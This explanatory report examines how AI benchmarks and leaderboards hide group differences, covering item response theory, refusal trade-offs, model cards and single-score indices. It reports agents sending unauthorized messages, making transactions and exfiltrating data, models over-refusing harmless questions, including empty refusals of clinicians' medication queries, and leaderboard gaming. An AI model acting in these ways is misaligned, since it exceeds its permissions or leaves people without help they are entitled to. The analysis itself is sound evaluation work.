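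Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, came mostly from unauthorized messages. With the policy, Terra's overall rate was 5.7%, nearly double Astra's. Terra's rate for unauthorized messages was 6.6%, compared with 1.4% for Astra, but the two were almost level on transactions (4.6% for Terra and 4.3% for Astra) and on data exfiltration (4.6% and 4.5%). On this test, a company whose agents never write to outsiders would have gained little from using Astra, the newer model, instead of Terra.

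### Several abilities in one score

OpenAI could split its results because it knew which kind of mistake it was counting. Many benchmarks mix different demands without labeling them. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, presents a method for separating these demands by looking at which models get which questions right.

The method builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It treats each answer as the result of the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version with two properties per question:

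Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 73% on a question with a discrimination of 1 and to 95% on one with a discrimination of 3. Software estimates these values together from a large table of right and wrong answers.

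BenchMIRT scores each model on more than one ability and estimates how strongly each question depends on each ability. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what any benchmark was supposed to measure. Two abilities appeared every time Ai2 repeated the analysis. One matched the general reasoning benchmarks, and the other most of the safety benchmarks.

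| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety scale seems to run backwards, since Ai2 treats HarmBench's correlation of −0.90 with it as a sign that the benchmark does measure safety. BBQ, the bias test that Boufaied and colleagues used, barely correlates with that scale but correlates strongly with reasoning. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and a grandson try to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any stereotype about age matters. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading more than prejudice. The correlation doesn't prove this, because developers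 who build models that reason well may also train them harder against stereotypes.

The abilities that such a method finds depend on the benchmarks used. Safety looks like a single ability when researchers analyze it alongside reasoning tests, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks alone and found three abilities, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single safety ability explained 47%.

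BenchMIRT also has practical limits. Ai2's 100 models all date from March 2025 or earlier. The method correctly predicted 79% of unseen answers, compared with 70% for a guess based on each model's average score. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models by their results on new questions. BenchMIRT is therefore more useful for diagnosing what a score measures than for choosing the best model.

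### Errors that cancel

People mostly agree on what counts as a failure in the workplace test, because nobody wants an agent to spend money without permission. They disagree much more about whether a joke is offensive or whether a city should close streets to cars, so a system that predicts or imitates such judgments can be right for some stakeholders and wrong for others.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses an invented example to show how badly an overall score can mislead. In it, two groups of equal size choose between two options, and a model predicts how many people in each group will prefer the first.

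| Share choosing the first option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The model predicts that 20% of one group and 80% of the other will choose a given option, when the actual shares are 80% and 20%. Each group makes up half the total, so the predicted and actual overall shares are both 50% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). Wu and Bodhwani measure the error by total variation distance, which for two options is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares for either option. The error is 0.6 for each group but zero for the two groups combined.

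This kind of error is worse than the ones in the first table of invented systems, where a low group score lowered the average slightly. Here the average doesn't change, because it compares two totals and the overestimate for one group cancels the underestimate for the other. Averaging the sizes of the group errors, as Guey and colleagues did with the shifts in urgency, would reveal the problem.

Real errors seldom cancel this neatly, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports a milder case. Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge text, and some tell the model to answer as a member of a particular group, hoping to get that group's view. Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models do this when rating how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared the ratings with those of real people from each group.

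When no group was specified, the models' judgments were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Specifying a group had little effect on average for models trained to follow instructions, the kind used in chatbots. But it moved the models closer to the real views of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. A developer who checked only the average might have concluded that the technique did little, and missed that it made the results worse for the groups it is often supposed to represent.

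### Group differences in simulated surveys

Some researchers use language models to simulate whole surveys, which is cheaper than interviewing thousands of people. The total can be right while the groups are wrong, so da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, score a simulation in three ways, each from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real answers and its simulated ones.
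- Adaptability compares the typical distance between two simulated groups with the typical distance between two real ones. It falls if the model makes groups too similar or too different.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances over all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as zero. It is high if the groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the simulation.

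In all three measures, the distance reflects how far people's answers would have to move along the response scale for one set to match the other.

da Silva and colleagues used four questions from the World Values Survey, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided the respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Over 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting an answer, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure about 0.06. Structure was the main weakness in 159 of the 164.

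These two medians are compatible because accuracy is easy to achieve when groups differ only moderately. If three groups agree with a statement at rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and a model predicts 50% for each, its accuracy is 0.93 even though it captures none of the differences between them. Many models in the study did predict differences between groups, sometimes as large as those in the survey or larger, but assigned them to the wrong groups.

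Structure can't replace accuracy, however, because it compares only the distances between groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the prediction is wrong, but the two groups are as far apart in it as in reality. An accuracy score would reveal the error, since it would be 0.4. Structure may also be low partly because of the survey itself. With hundreds of narrow groups, some differences between them are probably due to chance, and no model could reproduce those.

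da Silva and colleagues then trained models on Mexican survey answers to see whether this would help. It brought the simulated Mexican average closer to the real one, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. A combined score for accuracy, adaptability and structure within Mexico went down by 0.010. The models had become slightly better at imitating the average Mexican respondent and no better at reproducing the differences among Mexicans.

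### How many people should rate each item?

All these comparisons require several people to rate the same item, but most benchmarks collect very few ratings per item. Researchers usually ask three to five people to rate a response and keep only the majority verdict, so a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

An average rating can also hide disagreement. In one of Occhipinti and colleagues' examples, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment about abortion laws was. Both groups had the same average, but the men chose ratings in the lower middle of the scale, while the women's ratings ranged from one end to the other.

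*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. For example, 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items with one rater each, or 50 items with 20 raters each. The team built a simulator based on five sets of real human ratings and used it to generate results for two models, one worse than the other by a known amount. They then checked how reliably a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

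The Google study found that the comparison generally needed more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, but that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough. The best split between items and raters depended on the metric. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that extra items help more when a metric only checks agreement with the majority, while extra raters help more when it compares the full spread of opinions.

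The simulator treated every rating as independent, but a strict rater is likely to be strict about everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking individual raters in the simulation. On a set of 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people, this changed the best use of 1,000 ratings from 40 raters per conversation to 100 for a metric based on the spread of ratings. On a set of social media comments, it raised the number of ratings needed for the majority-vote metric from 500 to 2,500, though one rater per comment still worked best.

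These budgets are for an easy comparison, in which the worse model had 30% of its responses changed at random. Comparing two models of similar quality would take more ratings. Using many raters per conversation also conflicts with the lesson from HealthBench, because a thousand ratings with 100 people per conversation cover only ten conversations, far too few to include psychosis, eating disorders and everything else a health chatbot will face. On a fixed budget, an evaluator who wants to know how different people judge a system has to give up some detail about how it performs on different tasks.

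### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Even with enough raters, stakeholders may want incompatible things. A chatbot that helps someone write a phishing email harms the victim of the fraud, while one that refuses a harmless question because it sounds dangerous fails the person asking. A stricter model protects potential victims better but is likely to turn away more people with legitimate questions.

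Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this trade-off across 134 models. A model scores well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless ones that look harmful. Models that did well on either of the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Adding the three scores would partly cancel out the difference a buyer needs to see.

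When a benchmark mixes the two kinds of request, their weights can determine which system scores higher, as they did for systems A and B. About half of the prompts in XSTest are harmless, compared with 250 of 2,250 in WildJailbreak, which Ai2 also analyzed. The next table applies these two mixes to two invented systems.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with half harmless | Score with one in nine harmless |
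|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 98 | 70 | 84.0 | 94.9 |
| System F | 90 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

F scores higher on the first mix and E scores higher on the second. E scores higher whenever harmful requests make up more than about 71% of the test. Whoever chose how many prompts of each kind to include also decided, perhaps unintentionally, how much refusing a patient counts relative to helping a fraudster. Adding more raters, or more prompts in the same proportions, would not change that weighting.

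Sometimes the scoring rule, rather than the mix of cases, favors one stakeholder over another. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to 10 of the 610 conversations in HealthBench-Psych, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Under HealthBench's rules, these refusals scored around zero or below. Leaving them out would raise the model's score from 0.620 to 0.631. Flathers and colleagues say that they are not judging which refusal policy is appropriate, but scoring a refusal as a failed answer favors the person asking. WMDP instead counts a refusal to share dangerous knowledge as a success, even if the person asking is a biology student.

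Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not find this trade-off on AdvBench or Health-ORSC, two other benchmarks that involve harmful requests. Developers can also improve safety and helpfulness together. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was more helpful with legitimate ones than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

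## How often do developers report results by group, and what holds them back?

Developers release most models without publishing anything about how performance differs between groups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers had published at the release of 186 general-purpose models, dating from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025, and found nothing on the subject for 121 of them. Yet reporting results by group was a central purpose of the model card, which many of these developers use.

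### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- or two-page document. It would give results for single groups, such as women or older people, and for intersectional subgroups, such as older women. Where possible, each result would have a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true score.

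Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea beyond groups of people to other factors that can affect performance, such as camera type and lighting. They asked developers to list every factor likely to matter, state which ones the tests covered, and explain any difference between the two lists. Readers could then distinguish a group that did well from one that nobody had tested.

There was a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration began in 1998 to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Some earlier trials had enrolled only men, and women later received overdoses of the drugs. To support reporting intersectional results, Mitchell and colleagues pointed to a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. The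 judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

One of the paper's two example cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card gives four error rates by gender and age, with confidence intervals. The program missed more smiles among men than among women. It also often mislabeled older men as smiling, much more than any other group. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the program might suit an app that looks for fun moments in a photo album, but perhaps not one with a diverse audience. They suggested further training on pictures of older men.

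The same card states that it has no results by skin type because the photo collection had no labels for it. Mitchell and colleagues expected this problem to be common. They thought that test sets with such labels might not appear until developers routinely reported group results. But developers can hardly report those results without the test sets, so developers and test-set makers each have a reason to wait for the other.

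Their second example is a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. The test used made-up sentences in which only the word for a group changed. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while version 5 treated the groups much more evenly. Developers therefore have to rerun the tests for each new version, because the old group results go out of date.

A model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. The format did spread, and Liang and colleagues' 2024 study, which Reuel and colleagues cite, covered about 32,000 model cards. But developers mostly did not adopt the practice of reporting results by group along with the format.

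### Habits from research

Academic researchers rarely report results by group either. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, few broke down their scores in any way and none analyzed fairness, although the subject was already well known in the field.

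Only 26 of the 195 papers with evaluations gave error bars or some other measure of uncertainty. The share was higher in medical imaging (10 of 25 papers) than at the main computer vision conference (6 of 73). So most researchers in the sample did not report the uncertainty of their overall score, let alone the larger uncertainty of a score for a small group.

Hutchinson and colleagues explain this by what researchers want to find out. Someone who has invented a learning method wants to know whether it beats the old one, and a single average on a shared test is a reasonable answer, but someone who plans to use the model needs to know what will happen to the people it affects. The usual metrics don't show this well because they only compare the model's answer with the correct one. If a driving system overlooks a pedestrian, its accuracy falls by the same amount whether the person was on the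 sidewalk or crossing the road.

They think the danger is that companies adopt the researchers' methods for products. The study covers only research papers, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Grading 186 releases

Reuel and colleagues looked at the developers themselves. They graded each release on seven subjects, two of which matter most here. "Performance disparity" means differences in how well a model works for different groups, and "bias and harm" means stereotypes and other biased output. The other five were sensitive content, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labor of people who prepare data and moderate content. For the first two subjects, the grades meant the following:

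- 0: The developer reported nothing.
- 1: The developer mentioned the issue vaguely, for example by stating that it checks for it.
- 2: The developer gave a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, but little about the method.
- 3: The developer gave enough detail for readers to understand the test and interpret the result.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the grading. In a check of 390 grades, two people agreed exactly 85% of the time.

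The grades measure how fully a developer reports its tests. Reuel and colleagues did not assess whether the tests were sound, so a poor test gets a 3 if the developer describes it thoroughly. A developer that keeps its results internal gets a 0, even if the test was excellent.

Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources that appeared after the releases, 211 of which were entirely third-party reports, including peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. The average grade was 0.77 for first-party reports and 2.64 for third-party ones, which makes first-party reporting look much worse.

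The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the two averages treat missing evaluations differently. Every release was graded on all seven subjects, so a developer that reported nothing received seven zeros, which lowered the first-party average. The third-party average included only published evaluations, so outside researchers who never tested a model did not lower it.

The comparison is fairer without the releases that scored zero. The published figures imply that the 65 releases that reported something on performance disparity averaged about 2.0 on that subject, while third-party evaluations of Google's and Anthropic's models averaged 3.0 and 2.9. Third parties still explain their tests better, but the larger problem is that so many developers report nothing.

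The study's statistical analysis adjusts for differences between developers, countries and years, and still finds less detail in first-party reports on every subject except labor. The gap is largest for performance disparity. But the analysis uses the same grades, so it does not remove the problem with the zeros.

The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published after release, since the release documents alone average 0.56 across the seven subjects. The later reports tend to be fuller, but they can come too late to help anyone choose a model. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

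### Changes over time

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, particularly on environmental impact and bias. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The quarterly averages for performance disparity, however, show no clear decline. From 2022 onward they vary between 0 and 1.5, partly because some quarters had very few releases. Combining the quarters into years makes the pattern easier to see.

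| Average grade (0 to 3) | Releases | Performance disparity | Bias and harm | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell steeply after 2022, and reporting on bias fell by more than a third. Developers never widely adopted reporting on performance disparity. It was slightly more common in 2022, when there were only 17 releases, and has been low and roughly flat since.

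The mix of developers also changed from year to year, so these averages do not show that any particular company got better or worse.

### Differences between developers

The next table gives the average grades of nine well-known developers over all their releases in the study.

| Average grade (0 to 3) | Releases | Performance disparity | Bias and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 6 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
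| Alibaba | 10 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 11 | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Google | 15 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| Meta | 8 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Alibaba and Mistral are near the top of the table for performance disparity although they reported almost nothing on bias. This is probably because the grading guide counts a comparison between languages as a result on performance disparity, and a company that sells its models in many countries has good commercial reasons to publish one. Smaller developers fit the same pattern. EuroLLM, from a consortium of European countries, got a 3 for performance disparity and a 0 for bias, and the Indian developer Sarvam AI got a 2 and a 0.

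If this is right, fewer than 65 of the 186 releases report results for demographic groups. Some of the 65 probably compared only languages, and others may have received a 1 for a vague sentence with no numbers.

Outside researchers publish some of the results that developers don't, but they mostly test well-known models. The study includes 42 third-party results on performance disparity for Google's models and 36 for Anthropic's. For the six releases from Ai2, the nonprofit behind BenchMIRT, it found no such results from Ai2 or anyone else. A buyer of a lesser-known model may therefore find no results by group at all.

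### Three OpenAI system cards

Developers choose which groups to report separately, as OpenAI's cards show. In its 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI reported accuracy separately for a number of languages. A language model translated the questions, which came from fields such as science, law and engineering. This is a proper disaggregated evaluation, but it measures how well the product handles translated questions, not how well it serves people in the countries where those languages are spoken.

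The table also compares the agent with an older product, deep research. OpenAI made the grading stricter after scoring deep research but did not adjust the older scores, which would be about 3% lower in each language under the new rules. A reader who missed the note about this change would underestimate the agent's improvement.

The same card's fairness section reports results from BBQ, a test of bias in how a model reasons about groups of people. BBQ doesn't measure whether the product answers a 70-year-old's questions as well as a 30-year-old's.

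By the 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chapter on bias had only one test, First-Person Fairness, which checks whether a chatbot treats users differently because of who they seem to be. The chapter is less than a page long, while the tests of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, take up about seven pages. Length is a crude measure of how much attention OpenAI gave each topic, but the difference is large.

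OpenAI publishes detailed breakdowns by type of risk, such as the table of unwanted actions at work in its card for GPT-6 Astra. The card's safety overview begins with the model's ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That priority seems reasonable, but a table of security risks doesn't help a school or clinic find out whether the model works equally well for everyone it serves.

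### Explanations from ten interviews

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why developers report so little. Seven were at companies or nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organization.

Several people gave commercial reasons. One company employee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." An academic said that companies worry most about toxic output because it can embarrass them and is already part of their risk management. Bias and unequal performance seem less likely to damage their reputation. The grades are consistent with this, since half of the releases had something on sensitive content but only 35% on performance disparity.

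The employee who described the commercial calculation also said that bias was not a priority at the moment and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." This is one person's account of one company, but it could help explain why reporting on bias fell after 2023 even as models became more widely used.

Others blamed a lack of methods and staff. An academic argued that bias depends so much on context that no suitable tests exist, and a company employee said designing new ones is extremely time-consuming. One nonprofit had too few researchers to do the work. These reasons are less convincing for some subjects than for others. Nobody has a settled way to measure content moderators' working conditions, but Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018 how to compare a product's error rates between groups. For that kind of test, suitable data is often harder to find than a method.

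The interviews are weaker evidence than the grades. Reuel and colleagues found the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and seven of the ten were in the United States. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show them the charts of reporting over time before asking what had caused the trends. The answers are therefore informed guesses about a pattern the researchers had already found.

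### Inside the product teams

An earlier study, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022), looked more closely at the practical obstacles with 33 people from ten product teams at three technology companies. Their products included chatbots, fraud detection and software that finds skills in resumes. Seven of the teams then each attended two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation of their own product.

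Many developers struggled to decide what to measure. One team normally judged its text prediction tool by how often users accepted its suggestions. A lower acceptance rate among older people could mean that the suggestions were worse for them or that they preferred to type. The team had to invent a new metric for the quality of the suggestions before it could meaningfully compare groups.

The fraud detection team nearly fought over which metric to use. Fraud specialists wanted a strict system, while the business side did not want to flag almost every client. The team let its customers decide, and these were the companies that ran money-transfer services. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. This explains why the stakeholder metric was missing from the loan-screening example, since the people who would want it aren't paying for the product.

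Teams also struggled to decide which groups to test. They wanted advice from experts and from people in the groups concerned, but they usually spoke only to customers and users and often only to get feedback on a finished feature. So they relied on their own experience. One product manager worried that this would leave a gap between the harms the team looked for and the harms people actually suffered.

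The hardest obstacle was getting data on who belongs to each group, which a team needs to calculate the group's score. Company privacy rules often prevented teams from collecting this information. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their demographic details and samples of their messages, but one participant pointed out that this would produce data only from "people who type like us, talk like us."

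Mitchell and colleagues had suggested using public figures, whose identities are already known, and Buolamwini and Gebru did so with members of parliament. That works for faces but not for resumes or private messages. Developers of language models can also use paired requests like those in the emergency dispatch study, which need no data about real people. But these requests can't show how well a model understands the way members of each group really write.

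Privacy rules aren't the only obstacle. After the first workshop, Madaio and colleagues encouraged the teams to continue planning on their own, but none had discussed the subject by the second workshop, two to six weeks later. The participants had volunteered for a study of fairness, so other teams were probably doing even less.

Many participants felt pressure to launch quickly in new countries. One product manager said "the gas pedal is to the metal" and that anything that slowed the work would cause tension. The study predates the chatbot boom, and the pace has hardly slowed since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between November 9 and 18. Judging by the toxicity program, each would need its own set of group results.

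## Why do leaderboards and launches use one number, and what can be said for it?

In August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, introduced the small model Qwen 3.8 27B with a single number. The model had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind two models at least 25 times its size. Readers didn't need to know anything about the tests to see why he found this astonishing. Artificial Analysis, the company that publishes the index, later replaced some of the tests, and in September it listed Luna at 38.

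A single score is quick to grasp, but it depends on choices that few readers see. Publishers compute these scores by averaging test results, estimating an underlying ability from them, or turning votes into ratings.

### Averaging the tests

According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis calculates version 5.0.1 of its index by running nine evaluations, putting the results on a common scale, multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding them up.

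| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase, which covers long office projects, needs an extra step because its result is a rating, based partly on AI judges' comparisons of two models' work. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. The choice of divisor affects how much AA-Briefcase counts in the index. A 90-point lead adds about 0.7 points to the index (90 / 2,000 × 15), but it would add 1.35 points if the company divided by 1,000. The ratings give no basis for choosing one divisor over another.

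A total can also hide large differences between categories. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. The model would probably be less useful to a physics laboratory than one would expect from the total, and it might be more useful to an office.

### Estimating an underlying ability

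A plain average is fair only if every model has a score on every test, and most models don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. Averaging each model's available scores would repeat the problem with systems C and D, where the system with the easier test looked better.

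Their solution is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI. The index applies the item response theory formula given earlier to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch calls a model's ability its capability and a benchmark's discrimination its slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Models near that level of capability therefore differ more in their expected scores on ARC-AGI.

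Epoch fits these values to all the known scores, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval. Two models can be compared even if they share no tests, as long as other models link their tests.

Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks, though it doesn't set their weights by hand, and a different collection would produce a different scale. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy.

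### Turning votes into ratings

Arena has no test scores to combine, only visitors' votes. It turns them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the chess scale, the formula is:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests against each other. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of the time, and a 100-point lead to 64%. Software picks the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The curve relating rating leads to win rates has the same shape as Epoch's, but here a model competes against another model instead of a benchmark.

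Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes and B beats model C in 64%. The ratings then put A 200 points above C, which implies that A will beat C 76% of the time. If voters preferred C to A, no set of ratings could represent all three results. The ratings also only compare models with each other, so two models that both give bad medical advice could be 100 points apart.

People follow these rankings closely enough to bet on them. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner said that people had bet millions of dollars on Arena's results in prediction markets and that people in the industry openly discussed gaming them.

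### One lead taken apart

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, the plain average of three tests. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62 on the index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| | Astra | Sol | Difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (working at a command line) | 56 | 37 | +19 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (explaining existing code) | 62 | 54 | +8 | +2.7 |
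| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 68 | 72 | −4 | −1.3 |
| Index | 62 | 55 | +7 | +7.7 |

The effects add up to 7.7 rather than 7 because of rounding. Most of Astra's lead comes from one test, and the newer model did slightly worse on DeepSWE. That loss may be due to chance, since four points on DeepSWE's 113 tasks are four or five tasks.

Astra's lead over Sol depends little on weighting the three tests equally. If a buyer gives DeepSWE more weight and splits the rest equally between the other two tests, Sol leads only if DeepSWE counts for more than 77% of the score. Astra wins under about 94% of all possible weightings. By this standard, the single score is a good summary of Astra's advantage, even though it hides Astra's loss on DeepSWE. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) proposes a more general version of this check for rankings with many criteria, where exact calculation becomes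 impractical. It draws many sets of acceptable weights at random and examines the rankings they produce.

The averages also depend on whether the tests or the tasks count equally. When the tests count equally, each of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks has 1.7 times the weight of a DeepSWE task. Weighting all 303 tasks equally would reduce Astra's lead to about 5.9 points.

In October 2026 the company replaced DeepSWE, the only one of the three tests that Astra had lost, with another benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. Such changes keep the tests difficult and make them harder to cheat on, but a score of 62 from September can't be compared with a score of 62 from November.

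### The case for a single score

A company that needs an AI model usually has to settle on one, so it must decide whether a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another, even if nobody writes down how much weight each area gets. An index makes its weights public, and a buyer who disagrees with them can change them if the separate scores are available. Epoch AI went further in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, announcing plans to let users choose their own set of benchmarks.

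Few buyers have time to work through a full table of results for every model. Stulberg and Khandelwal report in *Tool School* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released almost 40 models in about a year, each with its own table. They call these tables "almost impossible to read" for anyone who doesn't already know the tests.

A long table also makes it easier to select favorable results. If two models are equally good and chance decides which one leads on each of fifty tests, each will lead on about 25. Either developer could then publish a launch chart showing only tests its model led on, using accurate numbers. An index with a fixed formula leaves less room for this, although a developer can still choose which index to quote. Epoch acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, so it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish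 both favorable and unfavorable results.

Rankings also focus competition. In *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks the keystone of the machine learning community. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, gives the standard example. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat other programs at classifying pictures from the ImageNet collection, and researchers across the field turned to deep learning. A shared score let deep learning win on results when many experts doubted it. In his essay *Benchmarking Culture*, Ben Recht similarly argues that machine learning researchers persuade each other by demonstration and that shared data makes the demonstrations convincing.

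Recht also gives a less flattering explanation for the average. People who want an evaluation to be fair and clear to every stakeholder turn it into numbers. To cover many situations, they test in many and report the average. That average doesn't show anyone's results separately, even though they wanted to take everyone into account.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," and Quanta reports that he considers them broken but fixable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out objections to them, including narrow research goals, gaming and models that exploit quirks of the test data. Language models have added another problem because they learn from huge amounts of internet text. A text about the book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems warns that a model's exposure to material resembling the test can distort its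 ranking. Competition for a single score makes such exposure more valuable to developers.

### How much one factor explains

The strongest argument for a single number is statistical. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single ability accounts for most of the differences between models, and how the tests are weighted matters little. Epoch compares its index to an IQ test for this reason.

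Ho and colleagues tested how well one number per model could reproduce scores on individual benchmarks. On average, it explained 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. It also explained 85% of the variation in the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, which they hadn't used to calculate the number. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data was 62%.

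These figures are impressive for such a simple method, but they exaggerate how much the number can help a buyer. The data covers both old and new models, and newer models are better at almost everything. Any two tests will correlate across such a range, just as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages. Buyers mostly choose between current models, which are much closer together, so specialized strengths matter more. In the study, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart.

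Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the programming test SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't cleanly capture what a model can do, and say they chose it mainly for simplicity.

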